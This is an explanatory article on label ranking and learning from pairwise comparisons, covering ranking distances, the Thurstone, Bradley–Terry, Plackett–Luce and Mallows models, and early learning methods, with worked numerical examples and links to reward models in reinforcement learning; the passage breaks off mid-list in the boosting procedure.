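# Label ranking and learning from human comparisons in reinforcement learning

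## The label ranking problem

Label ranking is the machine learning problem of predicting how a fixed list of options should be ordered, from best to worst, in a given situation. A label ranker learns from examples that order at least some of the options, based on a person's judgment or a measurement. *Preference Learning* (Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, 2010) gives the example of using demographic facts about a person to predict how they would rank several types of holiday apartment. Several groups of computer scientists formulated the problem independently in the early 2000s. Researchers later used label ranking to rank actions in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions. Label rankers usually learn from pairwise comparisons, which are now also used to train reward models, the functions that score a language model's outputs during training.

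*Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences* (Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2008) uses "preference" for any kind of order relation. Saying that *a* is preferred to *b* can mean that a person likes *a* better, but also that algorithm *a* outperforms algorithm *b* on some problem, or that student *a* graduates before student *b*. Some of the paper's test data came from 2,465 yeast genes, each described by 24 features. The task was to predict, for each gene, the ranking of the time points in a laboratory experiment by the gene's activity. For a gene with measurements of 2.1, 3.5, 0.7 and −2.5 at four successive points, the correct ranking is the second point, then the first, third and fourth. Whether human judgements are as regular as such measurements is a separate empirical question.

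### Instances, labels and rankings

An instance, written *x*, is what the labels are ranked for, such as a person, a gene or a dataset. A vector of features usually describes it. Labels are the options to be ordered, and every instance has the same finite set of them. A ranking is a strict total order of the labels, which means that one of any two labels always comes before the other and there are no cycles. A ranking can be written as a permutation π, where π(*i*) is the position of label *i*. For the ranking *cab* of three labels, π(*c*) = 1, π(*a*) = 2 and π(*b*) = 3. Three labels allow 6 rankings, but ten allow 3,628,800, so it is impractical to treat every ranking as a separate category and collect examples of each.

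A pairwise preference *a* ≻ₓ *b* states that, for instance *x*, label *a* comes before label *b*. With these terms the learning task has a short statement:

- Given: a set of training instances, a set of labels, and for each training instance a set of pairwise preferences between labels.
- Find: a function that maps any instance, including one absent from the training data, to a ranking of all the labels.

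The training preferences need not cover every pair. In an invented example from Hüllermeier and colleagues, there are three labels, and no instance has all three possible comparisons. One instance has *a* ≻ *b* and *c* ≻ *b*, which leaves the order of *a* and *c* open, so both *acb* and *cab* fit. Another has *a* ≻ *b* and *b* ≻ *c*, which implies *a* ≻ *c* by transitivity, so only *abc* fits. The learner has to fill such gaps from other instances with similar features.

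The preferences may also contradict one another. If the records for one instance contain *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c* and *c* ≻ *a*, no ranking satisfies all three. Hüllermeier and colleagues allow for such conflicts as observation errors, and their formal analysis assigns each instance a probability distribution over rankings instead of a single correct ranking. If a person puts *a* before *b* seven times out of ten, the data will contain both *a* ≻ *b* and *b* ≻ *a* even if every choice is recorded correctly. The Plackett–Luce and Mallows models are two standard models of the distribution over rankings.

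Authors use different terms for rankings that don't strictly order every label. In *A Structured Prediction Approach for Label Ranking*, Korba, Garcia and d'Alché-Buc (2018) call a ranking incomplete if it orders only some of the labels, and partial if it covers all of them but contains ties. The smallest incomplete ranking is a single pairwise comparison. A ranking that places three of ten labels above the other seven, with no order within either group, is partial.

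### Object ranking and instance ranking

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier proposed separate names for two tasks that are easy to confuse with label ranking. One is object ranking, in which the things to be ordered have features of their own. The usual example is a search engine that orders web pages. Its training data can come from clicks, on the assumption that a user who picks one link prefers that page to nearby pages left unclicked. Because the learned function uses properties of the pages, it can order pages that nobody has compared. In label ranking, the labels are only identifiers, and all the descriptive information is in the instance. The encyclopedia entry *Learning from preferences* describes object ranking as ordering varying sets of objects under constant preferences, and label ranking as ordering a constant set under varying preferences.

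In instance ranking, the training examples have grades whose order is already known. For example, a conference might have sorted past submissions into reject, weak reject, weak accept and accept. The task is to order new submissions so that papers deserving a higher grade come before papers deserving a lower one.

Authors use the phrase "learning to rank" for different tasks. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier use it for all three, while *Improving Label Ranking Ensembles using Boosting Techniques* (2020) uses it only for ordering the instances themselves and treats label ranking as separate. The tasks are also not fully distinct. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier point out that one can treat an instance and a label as a single object and learn one function that scores such pairs. If the labels also have features, the function can score labels that were missing from the training data. A reward model for a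 language model has this form, since it scores a prompt together with a response and the possible responses do not come from a short fixed list.

### Classification as a special case

Ordinary classification assigns one label to each instance, such as "cat" to a photograph. This assignment can be expressed as a preference for the correct label over each of the others. With *m* labels, there are *m* − 1 such pairwise preferences, and they don't specify an order among the incorrect labels. A label ranker trained on this data produces a full ranking, from which the user keeps only the top label.

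Multi-label classification assigns a set of labels, as when an editor files an article under both sport and politics. Every label in the set is preferred to every label outside it. Choosing two topics out of five gives 2 × 3 = 6 preferences out of 10 possible pairs and leaves the order within each group open. A ranking alone cannot recover the set, because it does not show where the relevant labels end. One extension adds a zero point to the ranking, with the relevant labels above it and the irrelevant ones below. *Learning from Label Preferences* (Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz, 2011) also treats hierarchical classification and classification into ordered grades under the same framework.

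### Utility functions and preference relations

A label ranker can represent what it has learned in two basic ways. The first is to fit, for each label *i*, a utility function *f*ᵢ that maps an instance to a score, and then sort the labels by score. If *f*ₐ(*x*) = 0.9, *f*_b(*x*) = 0.4 and *f*_c(*x*) = 0.7, the ranking for *x* is *acb*. Only the order of the scores matters, so 90, 4 and 7 would give the same ranking.

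If the training data contained utilities, the task would reduce to regression, which means predicting numbers. Usually the data contain only comparisons, and each comparison becomes a constraint, so that *a* ≻ₓ *b* requires *f*ₐ(*x*) > *f*_b(*x*). The learner looks for functions that satisfy the constraints as far as possible. *Label Ranking through Nonparametric Regression* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and Psaroudaki, 2021) models how such data arise. Each instance has a vector of true scores, random noise shifts the scores, and sorting the shifted scores gives the observed ranking. A further random mechanism may hide part of the ranking. If the true scores of *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the noise is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise reverses *a* and *b* about one time in four but puts *c* above *b* only about one time in 400. Under this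 model, contradictions in the data should occur mostly between options of nearly equal value.

The second representation models the comparisons directly, without scores. For each pair of labels, the learner fits a function that predicts from the instance's features which label comes first. The main method of this kind is ranking by pairwise comparison (RPC), which trains one binary classifier for each pair. Each classification problem is simple, and the training comparisons do not have to be converted into constraints on hidden scores. However, because the classifiers are trained separately, they can predict *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c* and *c* ≻ *a* for the same instance, so a second procedure must turn their predictions into a ranking.

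A preference relation can contain cycles and can leave two options incomparable. A utility function allows neither, because it assigns each option a real number and so always produces a total order, apart from ties. For example, a person choosing between a medical treatment with better survival and one with milder side effects may have no settled order between them, but a utility function will still supply one. The choice of representation is therefore partly an assumption about the preferences.

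### Why ask for comparisons

The usual argument for collecting comparisons is that scores are hard to give. Hüllermeier and colleagues observe that a single person can hardly keep to a consistent scale over many judgements, and that different people may not share a scale at all. For example, two reviewers with the same opinion of an item might score it seven and nine out of ten. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) lists inflated scores, conservative scores and biases that drift over time among the problems that comparisons avoid. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that annotators judging the behaviour of AI systems often cannot tell how to quantify success, and that quantifying it takes more mental effort than comparing two examples.

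Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested part of this case with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Across a variety of tasks, pairwise comparisons had less noise per answer than numerical scores and were typically faster to collect. Each comparison also typically carried less information, so which method estimates the underlying quantities better depends on the noise. Comparisons gave better estimates in the tasks where their noise was sufficiently low. The theoretical analysis in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* is consistent with this result. When both methods receive the same number of measurements, spread evenly over the items, their worst-case errors scale identically with the number of measurements and the number of items. Comparisons therefore have to be sufficiently less noisy than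 scores to give better estimates.

Comparisons also omit the size of a preference, which scores can record. The statement *a* ≻ *b* is the same whether *a* is slightly or vastly better. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore describes numerical feedback as significantly more expressive, despite the extra effort it requires.

### Distances between rankings

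To judge a label ranker, one needs a measure of how far its predicted ranking lies from the observed one. Two measures dominate the literature. The Kendall distance counts the pairs of labels that the two rankings put in opposite order, which statisticians call discordant pairs. With *m* labels it runs from 0 to *m*(*m* − 1)/2. The squared Spearman distance compares positions instead: for each label, take the difference between its positions in the two rankings, square it, and add up the squares. In symbols,

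D_Kendall(π, σ) = number of pairs *i*, *j* for which π and σ disagree about which comes first

D_Spearman(π, σ) = Σᵢ (π(*i*) − σ(*i*))²

Suppose the observed ranking is *abc* and the predicted ranking is *cab*. Both put *a* before *b*, but they disagree about the order of *a* and *c* and of *b* and *c*, so the Kendall distance is 2. Label *a* moves from position 1 to 2, *b* from 2 to 3, and *c* from 3 to 1. The squared differences are 1, 1 and 4, which add up to a squared Spearman distance of 6.

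Both distances can be rescaled to run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exact opposites. Kendall's coefficient is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6D/(*m*(*m*² − 1)), where D is the squared distance, which here gives 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

Korba and colleagues also consider the Hamming distance, which counts the labels that occupy different positions in the two rankings. The three measures treat the possible predictions for *abc* as follows:

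| Predicted ranking | Kendall | Squared Spearman | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *acb* or *bac* | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *bca* or *cab* | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| *cba* | 3 | 8 | 2 |

By the Hamming distance, the complete reversal *cba* is closer to *abc* than *cab* is, because *b* stays in the middle. The Kendall and Spearman distances order errors the same way with three labels, but can differ with four. Against *abcd*, the rankings *badc* and *bcad* both have a Kendall distance of 2, while their squared Spearman distances are 4 and 6. Squaring penalises moving one label two places more heavily than swapping two separate pairs of neighbours.

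When the observed ranking is incomplete, an evaluator can still count discordant pairs among the labels it covers, but the Spearman distance requires the position of every label. If only one label matters, both measures may be unsuitable. For that case, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier mention the position error, which measures how far from the top the predicted ranking places that label.

### States, actions and rewards

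*Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) connects the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with that of label ranking. In reinforcement learning, an agent, the program or robot that learns, takes an action *a* in a state *s*. The environment then moves to a new state, which may be chosen at random with probabilities that depend on *s* and *a*. The agent receives a number *r*(*s*, *a*), called a reward, for the action. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, such as the record of one game of chess. A policy assigns an action to each state. The usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight.

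In many domains, the choice of numerical rewards is largely arbitrary. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that in robot football, a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is hard to say by how much. Instead of assigning numbers, they have the agent learn to rank the available actions in each state. In label ranking terms, the state is the instance and the actions are the labels.

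## Probability models for the rankings people give

A single predicted ranking doesn't show how strongly the evidence supports it. If 51 of every 100 people with certain features prefer a seaside apartment to a mountain one, the best single ranking puts the seaside first, just as it would if all 100 preferred it. A probability distribution over rankings distinguishes these cases, so a label ranker can attach a confidence to each prediction, offer a set of rankings that contains the true one with high probability, or leave two labels unordered when the probability of either order is close to one half. A distribution also makes contradictory training data easier to handle, because the learner can use maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the distribution that makes the observed preferences as a whole most probable.

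In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) call the task of predicting a probability distribution over rankings "probabilistic label ranking". An unrestricted distribution has a free parameter for every possible ranking but one, so the usual models compute all the probabilities from a few parameters. Each model is based on a description of how a judge compares or ranks options.

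### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The oldest of these descriptions dates from 1927, when the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, tried to explain why an observer gives different answers to the same comparison on different occasions. His examples included lifted weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting. Each look at a handwriting sample produces an impression of its excellence, and the impression fluctuates from one look to the next. The judge compares the two impressions of the moment and reports which is higher. If *S*(*a*) is the centre of the impressions that *a* produces and σ(*a*) is their standard deviation, the law is

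*S*(*a*) − *S*(*b*) = *z* √(σ(*a*)² + σ(*b*)² − 2ρσ(*a*)σ(*b*))

Here *z* is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the proportion of judgments in favour of *a*. A proportion of 50% gives *z* = 0, and 84% gives *z* of about 1. The correlation ρ allows for dependence between the two impressions. It can be positive if a judge in a generous mood overrates both samples, or negative if one fine sample makes the other look worse, which is called a contrast effect.

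With a separate correlation for every pair, the law has more unknowns than observations. Thurstone therefore listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The simplest, Case V, sets the correlation to zero and gives all options the same standard deviation σ, so that

P(*a* ≻ *b*) = Φ((*S*(*a*) − *S*(*b*)) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a single observer, Thurstone did not regard the normal curve as an assumption, because he defined the psychological scale as the one on which the impressions are normally distributed. For a group in which each person judges a pair once, he acknowledged that it was an assumption. He thought it safe unless prejudices for or against particular elements of a sample split the group.

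### The Bradley–Terry model

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model with simpler arithmetic. Every option has a positive weight *v*, and

P(*a* ≻ *b*) = *v*(*a*) / (*v*(*a*) + *v*(*b*))

The judge's choice works like a lottery in which each option holds tickets in proportion to its weight. With weights of 4 and 2, the judge picks the first option two times in three. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with the first version, which Zermelo published in 1929 for chess results. If *r*(*a*) is the natural logarithm of *v*(*a*), the same formula becomes

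P(*a* ≻ *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

This is Thurstone's Case V with a logistic curve in place of the normal one.

The odds of preferring *a* to *b* are P(*a* ≻ *b*) divided by P(*b* ≻ *a*), which equals *v*(*a*)/*v*(*b*). Odds therefore multiply along a chain, because the middle weight cancels:

odds(*a* over *b*) × odds(*b* over *c*) = *v*(*a*)/*v*(*b*) × *v*(*b*)/*v*(*c*) = *v*(*a*)/*v*(*c*) = odds(*a* over *c*)

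In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If judges prefer *a* to *b* two times in three, and *b* to *c* two times in three, both odds are 2, so the odds of *a* over *c* are 4, a probability of 0.80. In Thurstone's Case V, scale differences add instead, and the same two proportions give 0.81. Bradley notes that the two models give very similar results in applications. They diverge more when preferences are nearly certain. If both proportions are 90%, Bradley–Terry predicts that judges will prefer *a* to *c* 98.8% of the time, and Case V predicts 99.5%. The predicted rates at which judges prefer *c* to *a* therefore differ by a factor of more than two.

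The product rule lets the model predict comparisons that nobody has made. Bradley illustrates the method with a taste test of four variants of one product, in which 372 comparisons covered every pair except the third and fourth variants. Maximum likelihood gives the weights for which each variant's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The weights were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so the model predicts that tasters would prefer the third variant to the fourth about 62% of the time. Among the pairs that tasters did compare, the first variant won 28 of its 140 comparisons with the second, against a prediction of 24.1, and a test of all these pairs together gave no reason to doubt the model.

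In Bradley's experience, the model usually fitted data from food research and consumer testing. When it did not fit, one or more products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have influenced judges whenever such a product was in the pair.

Estimation also requires that the comparisons link every option to every other, directly or through other options. If two variants had won every comparison with the other two, the estimated weights of the losers would have fallen to zero, even if the real difference was small.

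### From single choices to whole rankings

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce approached the subject from choices among any number of options. He proposed an axiom that Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, illustrates with Coke, Pepsi, 7-Up and Sprite. The probability that Coke is a person's favourite of the four must equal the probability that the favourite is a cola, multiplied by the probability that the person prefers Coke to Pepsi. If this holds for every set of options, and no preference between two options is certain, then each option has a positive weight and

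P(*i* is the choice from a set) = *v*(*i*) / (sum of the weights in the set)

The axiom implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the assumption that the relative odds of choosing either of two options do not depend on which other options are available. There are well-known counterexamples to IIA.

Repeated choice turns this rule into a model of rankings. The judge picks a favourite from all the labels, then a favourite from those that remain, and continues until none is left. If *l*₁, *l*₂, …, *l*ₘ are the labels in order from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

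P(*l*₁ ≻ *l*₂ ≻ … ≻ *l*ₘ) = ∏ₖ *v*(*l*ₖ) / (*v*(*l*ₖ) + *v*(*l*ₖ₊₁) + … + *v*(*l*ₘ))

With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for *a*, *b* and *c*, the ranking *abc* has probability 4/7 × 2/3 × 1 = 8/21. With only two labels, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, developed a family of ranking distributions with up to *r*! − 1 parameters for *r* objects and applied it to voting data. The version with one weight per object is now called the Plackett–Luce model. Marden describes Plackett's interpretation of it as a horse race, in which each horse's chance of winning is its weight divided by the total weight of all the horses. The chances for second place are calculated the same way among the remaining horses.

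### Deriving Plackett–Luce from noisy utilities

Thurstone's model assumes that a judge compares fluctuating impressions, while Luce's axiom only constrains the probabilities of choices. The two give the same choice probabilities if the fluctuations follow a Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential, instead of a normal one. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, attributes this result to Holman and Marley.

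To derive it, let each label have the utility *U*(*i*) = ln *v*(*i*) + ε(*i*), where the errors ε(*i*) are independent and P(ε ≤ *t*) = exp(−e^−*t*). The judge ranks the labels from highest to lowest utility. Now define *T*(*i*) = e^−*U*(*i*), so that the label with the highest utility has the smallest *T*. For any positive number *s*,

P(*T*(*i*) > *s*) = P(ε(*i*) < −ln *s* − ln *v*(*i*)) = exp(−*v*(*i*)*s*)

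This is the distribution of the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate *v*(*i*), such as a radioactive decay. The ranking is therefore the order in which *m* independent events occur. Label *i* comes first if its event happens at some time *s* and all the others happen later, which has the probability

∫₀^∞ *v*(*i*) e^(−*v*(*i*)*s*) ∏_{*j*≠*i*} e^(−*v*(*j*)*s*) d*s* = *v*(*i*) / Σⱼ *v*(*j*)

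When events occur at constant rates, the remaining waiting times after the first event have the same distributions as they had at the start. The formula for first place therefore also applies to second place with the first label removed, and so on down the ranking. Multiplying these probabilities gives the Plackett–Luce formula.

Yellott also found that other error distributions give the same model when judges only compare pairs, so even perfect knowledge of all pairwise probabilities would not show that the errors are Gumbel. Once judges also choose among three options, only the Gumbel distribution gives this model, provided that the errors are independent and identically distributed. Yellott gives an intuitive reason for singling it out. If a person choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered *k* identical copies of each, the probability of choosing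 coffee should stay the same. Among models of Thurstone's type, only those with Gumbel errors guarantee this.

All these formulas depend only on the ratios between the weights. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 400, 200 and 100, so the data can determine the weights only up to a common positive factor. Similarly, adding the same constant to all the utilities does not change the probabilities. Thies and colleagues note that a common convention is to make the weights sum to 1 for every instance. Weights are then comparable within an instance but not between instances. If label *a* has a weight of 0.6 for one person and 0.3 for another, *a* stands higher relative to the other labels for the first person, who may still like it less in absolute terms.

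### The Mallows model

Colin Mallows proposed a different kind of model in 1957. It has a central ranking π₀, and other rankings become less probable the further they lie from it. Marden describes the judge as someone who compares every pair of labels separately. Each answer agrees with the central ranking with the same probability *p*, which is above one half. If the answers form a consistent ranking, the judge reports it. If they contain a cycle, the judge discards them all and starts again. Each discordant pair in the reported ranking replaces a factor *p* with a factor 1 − *p*. Writing (1 − *p*)/*p* as e^−λ gives the formula

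P(π) = e^(−λ*D*(π, π₀)) / φ(λ)

where *D* is the Kendall distance, the number of discordant pairs, and φ(λ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. At λ = 0 all rankings are equally probable, and as λ grows the probability concentrates on π₀. Cheng, Hühn and Hüllermeier (2009), in *Decision Tree and Instance-Based Learning for Label Ranking*, give φ in a form that avoids adding up all *m*! terms:

φ(λ) = ∏ⱼ (1 − e^(−*j*λ)) / (1 − e^−λ), for *j* from 1 to *m*

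Marden warns that the probability of choosing one label over another in a separate comparison generally differs from the probability that it ranks higher in the finished ranking, because the restarts remove some combinations of answers more often than others. With three labels, a central ranking *abc* and *p* = 2/3, the judge has to start again two times in nine. The judge initially prefers *a* to *c* 67% of the time, but *a* comes before *c* in 76% of finished rankings.

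### The two models on one example

Because (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/2 when *p* = 2/3, this judge follows a Mallows model with λ = ln 2. Each discordant pair halves the probability, and φ(λ) = 1 × 3/2 × 7/4 = 21/8. The probability of *abc* is therefore 8/21, the same as under Plackett–Luce with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The two models assign the following probabilities to the six rankings:

| Ranking | Kendall distance from *abc* | Plackett–Luce | Mallows |
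|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* | 0 | 8/21 ≈ 0.381 | 8/21 ≈ 0.381 |
| *acb* | 1 | 4/21 ≈ 0.190 | 4/21 ≈ 0.190 |
| *bac* | 1 | 8/35 ≈ 0.229 | 4/21 ≈ 0.190 |
| *bca* | 2 | 2/35 ≈ 0.057 | 2/21 ≈ 0.095 |
| *cab* | 2 | 2/21 ≈ 0.095 | 2/21 ≈ 0.095 |
| *cba* | 3 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 |

Adding the probabilities of the rankings in which *a* comes before *b* gives 2/3 under both models, and so does the sum for *b* before *c*. For *a* before *c*, Plackett–Luce gives 0.80 and Mallows gives 16/21, or about 0.76. The Mallows odds of *a* over *c* are 3.2 instead of 4, so the product rule does not hold under Mallows. The difference comes entirely from the two rankings that begin with *b*. When *b* is first, *a* is four times as likely as *c* to come second under Plackett–Luce, but only twice as likely under Mallows, where swapping *a* and *c* changes the number of discordant pairs by one.

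A Mallows model gives every two neighbours in the central ranking the same odds, e^λ, of appearing in that order, so it cannot describe a person who is almost indifferent between *a* and *b* but strongly dislikes *c*. A Plackett–Luce model has a free parameter for every label but one, so it can describe this person, for instance with weights of 10, 9 and 1 for *a*, *b* and *c*.

### Making the parameters depend on the instance

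So far the weights, or the central ranking and λ, describe one fixed population of judgments, but in label ranking they have to change with the instance. Thies and colleagues describe the usual design as a function that maps an instance's features to the parameters, followed by a fixed formula, such as Plackett–Luce, that converts the parameters into a distribution. An earlier statistical model, A. Springall's version of Bradley–Terry, makes the logarithm of each option's weight a linear function of measured variables, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Bradley Terry model*.

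Cheng, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier (2010), in *Label Ranking Methods based on the Plackett-Luce Model*, use a linear function for label ranking. Every label *i* has its own coefficients, one for each feature of the instance:

*v*(*i*) = exp(α₁(*i*)*x*₁ + α₂(*i*)*x*₂ + …)

The exponential keeps the weights positive. Suppose there is one feature, *x*, and the coefficients of *a*, *b* and *c* are ln 4, ln 2 and 0. An instance with *x* = 1 has weights of 4, 2 and 1, so *abc* is its most probable ranking. At *x* = 0 all the weights are 1 and every ranking is equally probable. At *x* = −1 the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so *cba* is the most probable ranking. The learner adjusts the coefficients by gradient ascent, taking small steps that each increase the probability of the training rankings.

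Instance-based methods instead fit a small model for each new instance. They find the most similar training instances, typically between 5 and 20, and assume that one distribution generated all their rankings. The 2010 paper fits Plackett–Luce weights to these neighbours' rankings and then sorts the labels by weight. For a Plackett–Luce distribution, the resulting ranking is the best prediction under nearly all common measures of error, including the Kendall distance.

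The 2009 method of Cheng and colleagues fits a Mallows model to the neighbours instead. The most likely central ranking has the smallest total Kendall distance to the neighbours' rankings. No known algorithm finds it efficiently when there are many labels, so the method approximates it by giving each label points for its position in each ranking and sorting the labels by total points. The average distance of the neighbours' rankings from this central ranking then determines λ. With three labels, an average of about 0.90 discordant pairs gives λ = ln 2.

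The same paper uses the Mallows model to build decision trees. A decision tree sorts instances by a series of tests, such as whether a person's age is at most 30, and each end point, or leaf, holds one ranking. To group instances with similar rankings, the algorithm fits a Mallows model to the examples on each side of a test and prefers the test with the highest average λ, weighted by the number of examples. Cheng and colleagues value these trees because people can read them, and report that they are not much bigger than ordinary classification trees. On their 16 datasets, however, the trees had between 0.2 and 6.2 times as many leaves as trees that predicted only the top label.

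Both papers tested whether the fitted distribution indicates how reliable a prediction is. In the 2009 paper, predictions with a high λ tended to be accurate. In the 2010 paper, average accuracy fell as the researchers included instances whose predicted ranking had a lower probability. These tests show that more confident predictions tend to be more accurate, which is a weaker property than calibration. Thies and colleagues found that popular label ranking models are often poorly calibrated.

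### Learning from incomplete rankings

The probability of an incomplete ranking, which orders only some of the labels, is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete rankings that agree with it. In the example with weights of 4, 2 and 1, the comparison *a* ≻ *c* agrees with *abc*, *acb* and *bac*, and the sum is

8/21 + 4/21 + 8/35 = 4/5 = *v*(*a*) / (*v*(*a*) + *v*(*c*))

Under Plackett–Luce, the sum always simplifies this way, so the learner can apply the ranking formula to only the observed labels. This is because *b*'s waiting time doesn't affect whether *a*'s event or *c*'s happens first.

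Cheng and colleagues have no such shortcut for the Mallows model. If an example orders three of ten labels, 604,800 complete rankings agree with it. Their 2009 method therefore starts with a rough central ranking and fills in each incomplete ranking so that it is as close as possible to the centre. It then recalculates the centre from the completed rankings and repeats both steps until the centre stops changing.

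Leaving out the unobserved labels is appropriate only if they are missing for reasons unrelated to their rank. A person who names only a favourite has omitted the other labels because they rank lower. The correct probability for the answer *a* is then 4/7, the chance that *a* comes first. Treating the answer as an incomplete ranking that contains only *a* would give it a probability of 1, which carries no information. A partial ranking can also contain ties. If a person places *a* and *b* above *c* without ordering the two, the probability is that of *abc* plus that of *bac*, or about 0.61.

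In the 2010 experiments, Cheng and colleagues randomly deleted labels from the training rankings of 16 datasets. With complete rankings, the instance-based Plackett–Luce method was more accurate than its Mallows counterpart on 6 datasets and less accurate on 10. With 30% or 60% of the labels missing, it was more accurate on 11 and less accurate on 5. The linear Plackett–Luce method was affected even less by missing labels. On a dataset about types of glass, its Kendall coefficient fell only from 0.825 to 0.807 when 60% of the labels were missing, while the instance-based method's fell from 0.841 to 0.675. However, a linear function can fit poorly even with complete data when the ranking depends on the features in a more complicated way. On a dataset of vowel sounds, the linear method's coefficient was 0.586, compared with 0.851 for the instance-based method.

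The differences between the methods were not statistically significant in the experiments with missing labels. None of the 16 datasets contained rankings by people. The researchers derived the rankings from the probabilities a classifier assigned to each category, or from the relative sizes of several measurements, because they lacked suitable data.

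## Learning a ranking from pairwise judgements

Some label ranking methods learn from pairwise preferences without assuming that whole rankings follow a particular distribution, such as Plackett–Luce or Mallows. Two early methods, constraint classification and log-linear label ranking, fit utility functions. Ranking by pairwise comparison (RPC) models each pair of labels directly.

### Constraint classification

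In *Constraint Classification for Multiclass Classification and Ranking*, Har-Peled, Roth and Zimak turn label ranking into a single yes-or-no classification problem. Each label *i* has a vector of coefficients α(*i*), as in the linear Plackett–Luce method, but its utility *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the weighted sum of the features without the exponential.

The preference *a* ≻ₓ *c* then requires *f*ₐ(*x*) − *f*_c(*x*) > 0. If α is the long vector that joins the coefficients of all the labels, this difference is the inner product of α with a vector *z*. That vector has *x* in the block belonging to *a*, −*x* in the block belonging to *c*, and zeros elsewhere. With three labels and *x* = (2, 1), the preference *a* ≻ *c* gives *z* = (2, 1, 0, 0, −2, −1). The algorithm has three steps:

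1. For every training preference, construct *z* as a positive example and −*z* as a negative one.
2. Train a linear binary classifier on all these examples. Its coefficients are the vector α.
3. For a new instance, cut α into its blocks, calculate the utility of each label and sort.

An online version avoids constructing the long vectors. It goes through the preferences one at a time. For each preference *i* ≻ₓ *j*, if *f*ᵢ(*x*) is not greater than *f*ⱼ(*x*), it adds *x* to α(*i*) and subtracts *x* from α(*j*). Suppose all the coefficients start at zero and the instance (2, 1) has the preferences *a* ≻ *c* and *b* ≻ *a*. The first preference changes α(*a*) to (2, 1) and α(*c*) to (−2, −1), so the utilities of *a*, *b* and *c* become 5, 0 and −5. These violate the second preference, so the next update changes them to 0, 5 and −5. The resulting ranking, *bac*, satisfies both preferences. This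 procedure is the perceptron rule, an early method for training linear classifiers. If any set of linear utilities satisfies all the training preferences, the rule eventually finds one.

Har-Peled and colleagues compared their method, constraint classification, with the usual approach at the time, which trains one classifier per class to separate it from the rest. That approach can fail even when suitable linear utilities exist. For example, if three classes lie in order along a line, no single cut separates the middle class from the other two, but the utilities −*x*, 0.5 and *x* can give each class the highest score in its own region. In their experiments, constraint classification had lower error on several standard classification problems. It made no significant difference in preliminary tests on language problems such as labelling parts of speech, and the researchers could only conjecture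 why. All these tests measured whether the top label was correct, not the quality of the full ranking.

### Log-linear label ranking

Dekel, Manning and Singer, in *Log-Linear Models for Label Ranking*, describe the preferences for each training instance as a graph. The labels are points, and an arrow from *a* to *b* means that *a* should rank higher. The graph may leave most pairs unconnected and may contain cycles. The utility of label *y* for instance *x* is

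*f*(*x*, *y*) = λ₁*h*₁(*x*, *y*) + λ₂*h*₂(*x*, *y*) + …

The user chooses the base functions *h*, and the algorithm learns their coefficients λ. In an experiment on news articles, each base function corresponded to one word and one category. For example, the function for "inflation" and economics would equal 1 plus the logarithm of the word's count if the article contains the word and *y* is economics, and 0 otherwise.

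One could try to minimise the number of arrows that the utilities reverse, but this is computationally intractable in general. Dekel and colleagues therefore minimise a smooth upper bound on the error. For a single arrow from *a* to *b*, the bound is

log₂(1 + e^(*f*(*x*, *b*) − *f*(*x*, *a*)))

The bound equals 1 when the utilities are equal, about 0.18 when *a* leads by 2, and about 3.07 when *b* leads by 2. It is also the negative base-2 logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of *a* ≻ *b* when *f* is the logarithm of the weight. Minimising the bound over single arrows is therefore maximum likelihood estimation under the Bradley–Terry model, with some reweighting if instances have different numbers of arrows.

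The method can also treat several arrows as one unit. If a unit contains a label *i* and every label *j* that it should beat, the bound becomes

log₂(1 + Σⱼ e^(*f*(*x*, *j*) − *f*(*x*, *i*)))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability of choosing *i* from that set under Luce's axiom. For a complete ranking, adding these terms gives the negative logarithm of the Plackett–Luce probability. The same learning procedure can thus follow either from minimising ranking errors or from a probability model of choice.

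Dekel and colleagues minimise the bound by boosting, which repeatedly concentrates on the examples that the current function handles badly:

1. Set all the coefficients λ to zero.
2. Give each arrow a weight that is larger when the current utilities order its labels wrongly. For single arrows, the weight is the current Bradley–Terry probability of the reverse preference.
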